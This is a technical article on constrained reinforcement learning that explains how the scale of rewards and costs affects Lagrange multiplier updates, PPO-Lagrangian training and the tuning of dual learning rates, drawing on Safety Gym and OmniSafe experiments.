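# Reward and Cost Scaling in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

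## Rewards, costs and the multiplier between them

Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, the policy, by trial and error. The policy picks an action in each state, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. Constrained reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to each step and limits the total cost per episode. For example, a robot might earn reward for moving towards a goal and incur a cost of 1 for each time step in a hazard zone. The engineer wants the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the robot under, say, 25 hazard-zone steps per episode.

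The engineer could also train the robot on the reward minus a fixed penalty for each unsafe step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because nobody can work out before training how safe a given penalty will make the robot. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A limit of 25 unsafe steps is also easier to interpret than a penalty of 0.7 per step.

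### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a starting distribution, a reward function and a cost function. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t. A policy π then has an expected return and an expected episode cost,

J_R(π) = E[Σ r_t]  and  J_C(π) = E[Σ c_t],

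and the problem is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. A policy that respects the limit is feasible. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show everything that matters here. Many papers shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor slightly below 1; Ray and colleagues used plain sums over the episode.

The definition doesn't fix the unit of cost, so the same algorithms train on counts of unsafe steps and on speeds. In Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released, c_t is by default 1 when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a robot may be unsafe for 2.5% of an episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents the successor suite, keeps costs for touching pillars and entering hazards. It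 also adds tasks with a speed constraint, whose cost it describes as the Euclidean norm of the agent's velocity.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into the objective with a non-negative multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Suppose we choose λ for each policy to make L as small as possible. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain return. If the policy is over the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. Maximizing over policies after this minimization therefore finds the best feasible policy, which solves the original problem.

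The algorithms use the opposite order and look for the λ that minimizes the maximum over policies. The two orders can give different values. In convex problems, the values are equal if a candidate satisfies the constraint with slack, which is known as Slater's condition (Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization*). Constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the weights of a neural network, but Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the gap between the two values is zero for constrained reinforcement learning too. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) recounts this result. The proof covers the full set of policies, but any particular network can represent only some of them.

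In practice training alternates between two steps. The policy step holds λ fixed and improves J_R − λJ_C; the term λd does not depend on the policy and drops out. The dual update holds the policy fixed and moves λ against the slope of L, which is −(J_C − d):

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is the dual learning rate and J_C − d is the violation. λ rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, when cost is under it. Some code also caps λ. For example, *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists an optional upper bound. Convergence theory requires λ to change slowly compared with the policy, so that the policy adapts to each value of λ before the next update. In OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the developers warn that results are sensitive to η and the starting value of λ. Setting either too high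 reduces the return, while setting either too low may let the policy break the limit.

### λ as a price

L adds a return to λ times a cost, so λ has to carry the unit "reward per unit of cost". It is a price, and at the optimum it is a meaningful one. Let V(d) be the best return achievable under limit d, and suppose that the limit binds, so that the best policy uses all of it. Relax d by a small amount. The policy changes, its cost rises by exactly that amount, and because the policy was already optimal for L, the return rises by λ times the added cost. Hence

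dV/dd = λ⋆,

with the star marking the optimal value. Economists call this a shadow price, and *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrates it with a firm that makes goods from limited inputs: the multiplier of an input is what one more unit of it would be worth to the firm.

Some measured returns give a feel for the size of such prices. Spoor and colleagues trained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks under two cost limits each. With the dual update above, a small robot driving to goals averaged a return of 6.62 at cost 9.06 under the tighter limit, and 22.83 at cost 25.52 under the looser one. Between those two points an extra unsafe step bought about one unit of return. On a task where the same robot presses buttons, the corresponding figures (0.47 at cost 7.78, 5.59 at cost 26.73) give about 0.27. These are averages over a wide stretch of each curve and the runs were noisy, but they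 show why a multiplier that suits one task can be far off on another. On locomotion tasks, with returns in the thousands, the curves were generally steeper, which the researchers put down to the scales of return and cost. (The λ values in their own plots are not prices of this kind, since their code first rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient.)

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions collect what must hold at a constrained optimum, under mild regularity assumptions. With θ for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, they are:

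- ∇J_R(θ⋆) = λ⋆∇J_C(θ⋆). Any small change to the policy gains exactly as much return as λ⋆ times the cost it adds.
- J_C(θ⋆) ≤ d. The policy respects the limit.
- λ⋆ ≥ 0. Cost never earns a bonus.
- λ⋆(J_C(θ⋆) − d) = 0. Either the policy uses the whole limit or the price is zero, because nobody pays for more of an allowance that is not used up.

The alternating updates stop only where all four conditions hold. The policy stops changing when the first condition holds, and the dual update leaves λ unchanged only if the cost equals the limit, or if λ is already zero and the cost is below the limit. For a neural network policy, meeting these conditions shows that the policy is a stationary point, but not necessarily the best policy.

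### Critics, advantages and PPO

The policy step requires a measure of which actions helped. The value V(s) is the expected future reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same expectation after taking action a first. Their difference is the advantage, A_R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive for actions that do better than the policy's average in that state. The exact V is unknown, so a second network, the critic, is trained to estimate it. A cost critic estimates expected future cost in the same way, which gives a cost advantage A_C that is positive for actions that lead to more cost than average.

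The policy gradient turns advantages into an update:

∇J_R = E[Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · A_R(s_t, a_t)].

Actions with positive advantage become more probable, in proportion to the advantage, and actions with negative advantage become less probable. The gradient of J_R is linear in A_R, so replacing A_R with A_R − λA_C gives the gradient of J_R − λJ_C.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, reuses each batch of data for several gradient steps and limits how far they can carry the policy. Let w be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average of

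min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip holds w inside the given range and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, or a bad one 20% less, the objective goes flat and that sample stops pushing.

PPO-Lagrangian puts the combined advantage A_R − λA_C in the place of A. Spoor and colleagues call PPO the most widely used base for Lagrangian methods. In OmniSafe's version, each iteration reads the mean episode cost, updates λ, and then updates the policy with

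(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ).

The division makes the two weights, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), add up to one, so a large λ shifts the balance towards cost without inflating the whole update. The same combination turns up outside PPO. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, asked for the best feasible policy within a small distance of the current one. Their answer multiplies each action's old probability by the exponential of A_R − λA_C over a temperature, then renormalizes. (They write ν for the cost multiplier and λ for the temperature, which is worth knowing before comparing formulas.)

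The Lagrangian method works roughly as intended. Across 18 Safety Gym environments in 2019, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended training with 2.6% of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO and 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes its penalty at every update, kept 78% of the return but 59% of the excess cost. In more recent runs by Spoor and colleagues on the goal task, with a cost limit of 25, all three approaches tested exceeded the limit, two of them narrowly. The dual update averaged a cost of 25.52, a fixed multiplier picked from a sweep averaged 25.48, and a controller-style rule that also reacts directly to the current violation averaged 30.84. Across eight tasks, none of the three was consistently the best.

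### Centering and standardization

Most PPO code also standardizes the advantages before using them. For example, a batch of four reward advantages of −4, 2, 4 and 10 has a mean of 3. Centering subtracts the mean, which gives −7, −1, 1 and 7. The standard deviation σ_R is the square root of (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4, which is 5. Standardization divides the centered values by σ_R, which gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. This division removes the units of reward, which centering keeps.

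Standardizing the advantages keeps the policy's step size steady. The policy gradient is proportional to the advantages, so advantages ten times as large produce a gradient ten times as large, and a learning rate that suited the start of training, when the policy earned little, may be far too high by the end. After standardization, the typical advantage has size 1 in every batch. Optimizers such as Adam already provide some of this protection by dividing each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, but they adapt over many steps, while standardization takes effect within each batch.

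OmniSafe's data buffer has separate switches for reward and cost advantages. The reward switch standardizes the advantages, but the cost switch only centers them, although it is named "standardized_adv_c". With both on, the policy update takes a reward advantage that has no units and subtracts λ times a cost advantage that is still in units of cost.

### One iteration in numbers

SafePO is the algorithm library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium. The code example in its *Lagrangian Methods* documentation uses an episode cost of 50, a limit of 25 and a dual learning rate of 0.035. We also assume a return of 20, a current λ of 0.5 and unstandardized advantages.

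| Quantity | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Return J_R | 20 | reward |
| Episode cost J_C | 50 | cost |
| Limit d | 25 | cost |
| Violation J_C − d | 25 | cost |
| λ before the update | 0.5 | reward per cost |
| Penalty λ(J_C − d) | 12.5 | reward |
| Lagrangian L | 7.5 | reward |
| Dual learning rate η | 0.035 | reward per cost squared |
| λ after the update | 1.375 | reward per cost |

Under the textbook rule, the new λ is 0.5 + 0.035 × 25 = 1.375. SafePO instead passes the violation through Adam, and a freshly started Adam would increase λ by about 0.035, to 0.535, regardless of the size of the violation.

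The policy step then uses the new multiplier. An action such as a shortcut through a hazard might have A_R = 3 and A_C = 4. With the old multiplier of 0.5, its combined advantage was 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and training would have made it more probable. With the new multiplier of 1.375, its combined advantage is 3 − 1.375 × 4 = −2.5, or about −1.05 after division by 1 + λ, and training makes it less probable. The sign changes because the action earns 0.75 units of reward per unit of cost, and the multiplier has risen from below 0.75 to above it.

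Suppose the engineer had logged each unsafe step as 10 instead of 1 and written the limit as 250. The robot, the hazard and the requirement would be the same. Which numbers in the table would change, by what factor, and would the robot behave differently?

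## How signal scale sets the penalty's strength and the multiplier's speed

If the engineer logs each unsafe step as 10 instead of 1 and changes only the limit to match, the robot trains very differently. The logged violation rises from 25 to 250, so the textbook dual update adds 0.035 × 250 = 8.75 to λ instead of 0.875. The larger multiplier then applies to a larger cost, so in the next policy update each unsafe step weighs 9.25 × 10 = 92.5 units of reward rather than 1.375.

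| Quantity | Unsafe step logged as 1 | Logged as 10, same η and λ | Logged as 10, η and λ converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode cost | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Limit | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Violation | 25 | 250 | 250 |
| Dual learning rate η | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.00035 |
| λ before the update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| λ after the update | 1.375 | 9.25 | 0.1375 |
| Weight of one unsafe step before | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
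| Weight of one unsafe step after | 1.375 | 92.5 | 1.375 |

The last two rows give the equivalent multiplier μ, which is the weight on the raw cost relative to the raw reward. μ determines the trade-off that the policy learns, while the stored λ can't be interpreted without knowing the units. The earlier shortcut through the hazard has a reward advantage of 3 and a raw cost advantage of 4. Under the new log, its combined advantage drops from 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to 3 − 0.5 × 40 = −17 before λ changes.

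To restore the original training behavior, the engineer has to divide λ by 10 and η by 100. The factors differ because λ has units of reward/cost, while η has units of reward/cost².

### The mean and the spread of cost

The policy step and the dual update depend on different statistics of the cost. The policy step uses the cost advantage, which averages to zero over the policy's own actions in every state, so it reflects only differences between actions and not the general level of cost. The dual update uses J_C − d, which depends only on that level.

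Two tasks can have the same constraint violation but very different cost advantages. Suppose two robots both average 50 unsafe steps per episode under a limit of 25, with a multiplier learning rate of η = 0.035, a multiplier λ that starts at zero, and unstandardized reward advantages of about 3. One robot drives through an open arena and can steer around most hazards, so its cost advantages are typically about 4. The other has to cross a hazardous floor to get anywhere, so 48 of its 50 unsafe steps happen whatever it does, and its cost advantages are typically about 0.1.

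Both multipliers rise by 0.875 in the first update. In the open arena, the penalty on a typical costly action is then 0.875 × 4 = 3.5, which outweighs the typical reward advantage. On the hazardous floor, it is only 0.0875. There, λ takes 35 updates to reach 30, where the penalty matches the typical reward advantage. The robot can then remove only the two avoidable unsafe steps, so its cost stays at 48 and λ keeps rising by about 0.8 per update until training ends. In code that divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, the reward's weight falls to about 3% when λ passes 30 and to about 0.1% after a thousand updates, by which point the robot has almost stopped learning its task.

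A constant background in the cost function has the same effect in a milder form. Adding 0.01 to the cost of every step in a 1,000-step episode leaves the cost advantages unchanged, because no action becomes costlier relative to any other, but it increases the violation by 10 and raises λ by an extra 0.35 per update. (If episodes can end early, a constant cost also favors ending them, so it does affect behavior.) Subtracting the background from the cost or adding its episode total to the limit fixes the problem. Changing the cost's units doesn't help, because it multiplies the mean and the spread by the same factor.

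### Deriving the effective dual step

Let J_R, J_C and d stand for the raw quantities, in whatever units the engineer thinks in. Scaling and normalization can change what the code works with, but up to an overall factor the policy step still follows

∇J_R − λk∇J_C,

where k is the weight on the raw cost gradient per unit of λ. The equivalent multiplier is therefore μ = kλ. The dual update may also receive a rescaled violation, g(J_C − d), where g is the dual signal per raw unit of violation. One plain gradient update changes λ by ηg(J_C − d), and μ changes by k times as much:

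Δμ = η · k · g · (J_C − d).

The effective dual step is ηkg. Multiplying all costs and the limit by α, with no normalization anywhere, scales both the cost advantages (k = α) and the violation (g = α), so the effective dual step becomes α²η.

Multiplying the rewards by ρ instead makes the policy follow ρ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, which equals ρ(∇J_R − (λ/ρ)∇J_C), so k = 1/ρ. The violation does not include the reward, so g = 1 and the effective dual step is η/ρ. With both changes, the effective dual step is α²η/ρ.

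The optimal weight μ⋆ is the shadow price of the raw limit, which no rescaling can change. The optimal λ has to absorb the change in k:

λ⋆ = μ⋆/k = ρμ⋆/α.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports the reward half of this result. Scaling all rewards by ρ leaves the best policy unchanged but scales λ⋆ by ρ, so the initial λ and every gain in the update rule must also scale by ρ. The paper's runs with rewards scaled up and down by a factor of 10 were consistent with this. Scaling costs is more dangerous because the factor enters both the penalty and the multiplier's update.

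The plain dual update adds up violations, so as long as λ never touches zero, the raw violations over a run must sum to (μ_end − μ_start)/(ηkg). On the previous section's goal task, an unsafe step was worth about one unit of return, so μ must reach about 1 to offset it. With η = 0.035 and α = 1, raising μ from 0 to 1 takes 1/0.035, or about 29 units of violation, which is little more than one update at a violation of 25. The required total is proportional to 1/α². With α = 0.1 it is about 2,900 units, or 115 such updates. With α = 10 it is 0.29 units, and a single update at a violation of 25 raises μ to 87.5.

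The factor g also depends on how the code measures the violation. If a robot is unsafe on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, the episode total is 25, the average per step is 0.025, and the discounted sum with a discount factor of 0.99 is about 2.5. If a programmer changes the dual signal from the episode total to the average per step, converts the limit to match and leaves the advantages alone, g falls to 0.001 and the multiplier moves a thousand times more slowly. With the discounted sum, it moves ten times more slowly. Stooke and colleagues used undiscounted episode costs in their dual update, which was possible because their episodes had a fixed length. The Lagrangian baseline in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead compares the cost critic's discounted estimate with a threshold. The same dual learning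 rate would therefore change the multiplier at different speeds in the two setups.

### Limits, starting values and caps

All of this assumes that the limit is scaled together with the costs. If a wrapper multiplies the costs by α and d stays where it was, the constraint αJ_C ≤ d means

J_C ≤ d/α.

With a limit of 25 and α = 10, the robot may make only 2.5 unsafe steps per episode. With α = 0.1 it may make 250, so the constraint may never bind and λ may fall to zero. A badly scaled limit is worse than a badly scaled η because it changes the constraint itself, not just how training approaches it. It is also easy to miss, because the logged cost settles at the configured limit of 25 and only a count of raw unsafe steps reveals the error.

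The effective starting value of λ also depends on k. The initial equivalent multiplier is αλ₀/ρ, so a starting value of 1 penalizes an unsafe step by 10 units of reward if its logged cost is 10. SafePO documents a starting value of 0.001, while Spoor and colleagues started at 1. OmniSafe raises any starting value below 0.00001 to 0.00001, which rarely matters in ordinary units.

A cap on λ needs more care, because it limits μ to αλ_max/ρ. Suppose the engineer logs cost as a fraction of the episode, so that each of the 1,000 steps adds 0.001 when it is unsafe and the limit is 0.025. This natural choice sets α to 0.001. On the goal task, λ⋆ would be about 1,000. A cap of 100, which Spoor and colleagues set for their controller-style rule, would hold μ at 0.1, a tenth of the required value. The run would end with λ at its cap and the cost over the limit, as if the algorithm could not solve the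 task.

Without the cap, the same run would fail because μ would grow too slowly. The effective dual step is 0.035 × 0.001², so at a constant raw violation of 25, μ would take more than a million updates to reach 1. The runs of Spoor and colleagues lasted 35 million environment steps in epochs of 20,000, which allows 1,750 dual updates at one per epoch.

The effect of dividing by 1 + λ also depends on the units. The same trade-off, μ = 1, corresponds to λ = 10 at α = 0.1 and to λ = 0.1 at α = 10. The divisors are 11 and 1.1, so two runs with identical raw gradients take policy steps that differ by a factor of ten. Adam cancels most of this difference when it updates the policy, but plain gradient ascent doesn't.

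### Adam in the dual update

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies by the learning rate. At the first update each average contains a single value, so the ratio is 1 or −1, depending only on the sign of the violation. In the SafePO example, this makes the first step about 0.035 instead of 0.875, and it would still be about 0.035 if the log recorded each unsafe step as 10.

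This removes one of the two factors of α. The violation used to update λ no longer depends on the scale of the cost, but the cost advantage that λ multiplies still does. With raw advantages, μ therefore changes by αη/ρ per update.

The cancellation is less complete within a run than between runs. With the default settings in PyTorch, which OmniSafe is built on, Adam averages the gradient over roughly the last ten updates and the squared gradient over roughly the last thousand. Suppose the violation stays at 25 for a hundred updates and then drops to 1. Fifty updates later, the average of the squares still reflects the earlier violations, and Adam adds about 0.002 to λ per update, while the plain rule would add 0.035. In this example, Adam starts 25 times slower than the plain rule and is still nearly 20 times slower near the limit. Its step depends on the size of the current violation relative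 to earlier ones. The shorter average also causes some lag. If the violation had dropped from 25 to 0, λ would have risen by about another 0.3 before it stopped.

Adam also limits how far λ can move. At about 0.035 per update, λ can reach about 61 in 1,750 updates. The engineer who logs cost as a fraction of the episode and needs λ = 1,000 would need nearly 29,000 updates, which is far fewer than a million but still many times the length of the run.

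The documented update rule may not be the one an experiment used. OmniSafe's guide and a comment in its source code both give the plain rule, with η times the violation, but the code builds a loss of −λ(J_C − d) and passes it to whichever PyTorch optimizer the configuration names. The printed formula is correct for SGD, but with Adam it overstates the first step by a factor equal to the size of the violation.

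The same ambiguity affects published comparisons. Spoor and colleagues, who ran their experiments in OmniSafe, compare a gradient-based rule for updating λ with a controller-style rule. They write the gradient-based rule as plain gradient ascent and list η = 0.035 without naming an optimizer. The controller-style rule multiplies the accumulated violation by an integral gain, which they list as 0.0001. At a violation of 25, that gain adds 0.0025 to λ per update, while the gradient-based rule adds 0.875 if the optimizer was plain gradient ascent and about 0.035 if it was Adam. The gradient-based rule was therefore 350 or 14 times faster at that violation, and some of the difference between the results may come from speed alone. Spoor and colleagues note that they tried only one configuration of the controller.

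### Exponents for common setups

The table shows what happens when the costs and the limit are multiplied by α, the rewards are multiplied by ρ, and nothing else changes. An exponent of 2 means that multiplying the signal by 10 multiplies the listed quantity by 100. For the plain rule, "step" means the effective dual step. For Adam, whose steps don't grow with the violation, it means the change in μ per update at a steady violation.

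| Advantages | Dual update | λ⋆: α | λ⋆: ρ | Step: α | Step: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Plain gradient | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Raw | Adam | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Standardized separately | Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Standardized separately | Adam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward standardized, cost only centered | Plain gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward standardized, cost only centered | Adam | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

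The last two rows describe OmniSafe with both of its advantage switches on. Standardizing the reward advantages makes λ insensitive to ρ, but the cost advantages keep their units even with the cost switch on, so the full α² remains under the plain rule. An engineer relying on the cost switch's name would therefore expect the behavior in the third row, but the fifth row applies.

When reward and cost advantages are standardized separately, the scale of the cost affects μ only through the violation, which is not standardized. The setup in the fourth row does not depend on constant factors, so it can be reused when the units change, but that doesn't make η = 0.035 a good choice for a particular task. In raw units, the weight k is then σ_R/σ_C, which differs between tasks and changes during training.

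The table also gives the conversion for a change of units. With raw advantages and the plain rule, an engineer who multiplies the costs by 10 should divide η by 100 and both the initial λ and any cap by 10. With Adam, the engineer should divide all three by 10. Using the first conversion with Adam makes the multiplier change ten times too slowly.

### A toy problem

A one-parameter problem illustrates how the effective dual step affects the course of training. The policy is a single number x, with reward −½(x − 2)², cost x and cost limit 1. The best choice is x = 2 without the constraint and x = 1 with it. At x = 1 the slope of the reward is 1, so the shadow price is μ⋆ = 1.

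Multiply the cost and the limit by α, and let x and λ move continuously along their gradients, with a policy learning rate of 1. Written in terms of μ = αλ, the two updates are

dx/dt = 2 − x − μ  and  dμ/dt = α²η(x − 1).

Both stop at x = 1 and μ = 1. Let e = x − 1 be the violation in raw units. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

e″ + e′ + α²η·e = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. The stiffness of the spring is the effective dual step. Solutions have the form e^(st), where s satisfies the characteristic equation

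s² + s + α²η = 0,  so  s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4α²η))/2.

If α²η is below ¼, both roots are real and the violation decays smoothly. Above ¼, the roots are complex and the violation oscillates. The table uses η = 0.05.

| α | α²η | λ⋆ | Roots s | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 10 | −0.0005 and −0.9995 | Smooth, time constant about 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.053 and −0.947 | Smooth, time constant about 19 |
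| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.5 ± 2.18i | Oscillates with period 2.9, fades with time constant 2 |

The time constant is the time in which the violation shrinks to about 37% of its value. A tenfold difference in the units of cost can determine whether a run settles in a reasonable time or has hardly begun to settle. Oscillation begins once α exceeds √5, or about 2.24. With α = 10, and starting from x = 2 and λ = 0, x drops below the limit to 0.51 on its first swing, while μ rises to about 2.5 times its correct value before falling back.

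The oscillating run settles quickly under the assumption that the policy and the multiplier change continuously and at the same time. In convergence theory, the preferred case is a policy that adapts fully to each multiplier, which in the toy problem means x = 2 − μ. Each dual update then multiplies the error in μ by 1 − α²η. The error shrinks by 5% per update for α = 1 and by 0.05% for α = 0.1, so the time constants are nearly the same as before. For α = 10, the factor is −4. Starting from zero, μ jumps to 5, and the next update would take it to −15, so the rule clips it to zero. μ then alternates indefinitely between 0 and 5, which is five times the correct penalty.

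Whether the runs in the table are smooth also depends on the curvature of the reward. Stooke and colleagues, building on Platt and Barr's 1988 analysis, write the general equation for many parameters, in which the damping comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. In the toy problem the cost is linear, so the middle term of the equation comes only from the reward, which has curvature 1. If the reward has curvature a, the equation becomes s² + as + α²η = 0, and oscillation begins at α²η = a²/4. With a = 0.1 the threshold is 0.0025, so the run at α = 1 would also oscillate.

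In this weakly damped regime, a slow multiplier does not prevent oscillation. For a given initial error in μ, the period and amplitude of the cost swings are both roughly proportional to 1/√(α²η), so a slower multiplier lets the cost climb further and stay high for longer before the penalty grows enough to bring it down.

### Experiments on the multiplier's learning rate

The 2020 measurements by Stooke and colleagues match the weakly damped case better than the smooth one. They trained simulated robots in Safety Gym with the plain dual update and varied its learning rate over several orders of magnitude. On a task where a four-legged robot walks to goals under a cost limit of 50, raising the learning rate made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but returns fell at the highest learning rates.

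Stooke and colleagues examined why returns fell when a robot learned to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. With a learning rate of 0.001 for the multiplier λ, the cost oscillated clearly. A rate of 0.1 removed the oscillations but lowered returns in the long run. At this higher rate, the cost's share of the update, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes during the first 500 iterations. The researchers concluded that these swings left the robot less opportunity to learn from reward.

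These runs also suggest how changing the cost units would affect training. With raw advantages and the plain rule, raising η by a factor of 100 has the same effect on μ as raising α by a factor of 10, apart from the division by 1 + λ. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.1 is therefore close to logging each unsafe step as 10 instead of 1. The engineer in the opening example could expect a robot that meets its limit promptly but does its task poorly, and might mistake the change for an improvement by looking only at the cost curve.

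Stooke and colleagues also tested adding a term proportional to the current violation, so that λ responds immediately rather than only after violations accumulate. This term adds damping to the spring equation. Across four tasks with robots of different complexity, it reduced the total violation during training for learning rates below 0.1. Above that, the accumulated term dominated. Because a wider range of learning rates works, the method tolerates badly scaled costs better. It still depends on the cost scale, since the gain on the proportional term has the same unit as η and also scales with α².

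Zhang and colleagues reported similar trouble in 2022 on six tasks ranging from balancing a pole to driving. Raising the dual learning rate could degrade performance dramatically, especially in a method that uses a neural network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. They advised keeping the dual learning rate far below the policy's learning rate. This agrees with the theory, which calls for a slow multiplier, but it compares two learning rates with different units instead of comparing how fast μ and the policy change. A dual learning rate of 0.0001 can be slow with costs of 1 per unsafe step, but with costs of 100 it makes the multiplier 10,000 times faster.

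### The best fixed multiplier on eight tasks

A fixed multiplier does not change during training, so a sweep over fixed values isolates the effect of the penalty's strength. The return and cost curves in the previous section come from such a sweep by Spoor and colleagues. The first version of their paper, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covered four navigation tasks, and the 2026 version added four locomotion tasks with speed constraints. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last, with 10 random seeds per multiplier. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training, smoothed the curves, and took λ⋆ to be the multiplier at which the cost crosses the limit.

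| Task | λ⋆ at limit 25 | λ⋆ at the other limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.8 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.7 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At the common limit of 25, the best multiplier λ⋆ varies by a factor of about six across tasks, from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons. As expected, a tighter limit raises λ⋆ on every navigation task, and a looser one lowers it on every locomotion task. The size of the change is hard to predict. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raises λ⋆ by a third on the circle task but triples it on the push task. The value of 0.07 for Hopper is less reliable than the others because it lies outside the range of the sweep.

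The meaning of these numbers depends on the units of λ, which would normally depend on whether the code standardized the advantages. Spoor and colleagues don't mention standardization in their list of settings, but they rescale the cost gradient, so any constant factor on the rewards, the costs or either set of advantages cancels. λ therefore has no units in their experiments, whether or not the code also standardized the advantages. At λ = 1, the reward and the cost influence the policy equally.

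The differences in the table therefore can't come from the units of reward and cost. They reflect the tasks, the limits and the course of training. The values also don't transfer directly to code without the same rescaling. The equivalent multiplier there is λ times the ratio of the gradient lengths, which changes as the policy learns even when λ is fixed.

The values are also noisy. The variance between seeds was high, and on the circle task the cost curve is so steep that smoothing shifted the crossing point. Policies trained at the λ⋆ found for a limit of 25 had an average cost of 4.75. The sweep for a single task took 250 runs of about 23 processor core-hours each, or more than 5,700 core-hours in total.

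A fixed multiplier that works well with one algorithm may not work well with another. In preliminary runs on the circle task, Spoor and colleagues replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data, and tested 15 multipliers with five seeds each. The curve of return against cost had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO offered the better trade-off.

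## Normalizing rewards and costs before the critics see them

Engineers can rescale rewards and costs before any network trains on them, usually in a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the training algorithm. Some wrappers divide by a constant and others by a statistic that changes during training. Some also unintentionally change the constraint.

### Fixed constants

Suppose a simulator logs contact forces in newtons, and a robot averages 50,000 per episode under a limit of 25,000. Dividing both numbers by 1,000 gives 50 and 25. The constraint is unchanged because a policy meets the new limit exactly when it meets the old one. To keep the same training behavior with raw advantages and the plain dual rule, the engineer also has to multiply η by a million and the starting value and cap of λ by 1,000.

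Dividing the costs also changes the values the cost critic has to learn. In a 1,000-step episode, 50,000 newtons is 50 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the expected future cost is about 5,000. After the division it is about 5. A new network outputs values near zero, and Adam's steps don't grow with the error, so a critic with SafePO's learning rate of 0.0003 takes far longer to reach 5,000 than 5. But if costs are so small that the true values are around 0.005, an untrained critic's random outputs can be many times larger than those values, and the cost advantages are mostly noise for a while.

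Reward critics have the same problem. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports that unconstrained PPO earned about 5,978 per episode on a task where a four-legged robot runs and about 25 on one where a simple robot drives to goals. With a discount factor of 0.99, typical values are about 600 and 2.5. Dividing the running task's rewards by 200 would let both tasks share critic settings, but it would also divide λ⋆ by 200 and multiply the effective dual step by 200.

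An engineer can take the constant from a short trial run, freeze it and work out these conversions once. But a constant that suits an untrained robot may be far off by the end of training.

### Indicator costs

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the choice of a constant by restricting the cost function. Their agents were characters navigating video-game maps, and each cost was 1 on steps where a given behavior occurred and 0 otherwise. The discounted episode cost is then

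J_C = Z · p,  with  Z = Σ γ^t,

where p is the share of steps that show the behavior, with earlier steps weighted more heavily if γ is below 1. Dividing both sides of J_C ≤ d by Z leaves p ≤ d/Z, so the limit becomes a rate between 0 and 1. A designer who wants the character to stay off lava 99% of the time sets it to 0.01.

A rate is easy to choose in advance. Roy and colleagues contrast this with the experiments of Zhang, Vuong and Ross, who first had to train unconstrained PPO to find the typical range of costs.

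Roy and colleagues also tested fixed penalties, trying seven weights for each requirement. With two requirements, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced a policy that met both and did the task well. With three, none of the 343 did. When they trained constrained agents on one requirement at a time, the agents met each of the five they tried. An agent trained on all five at once met them but failed the task until the researchers added another constraint, that it reach its goal in 99% of episodes. Every cost was already on the same 0-to-1 scale, but this did not determine how much the costs together should weigh against the reward.

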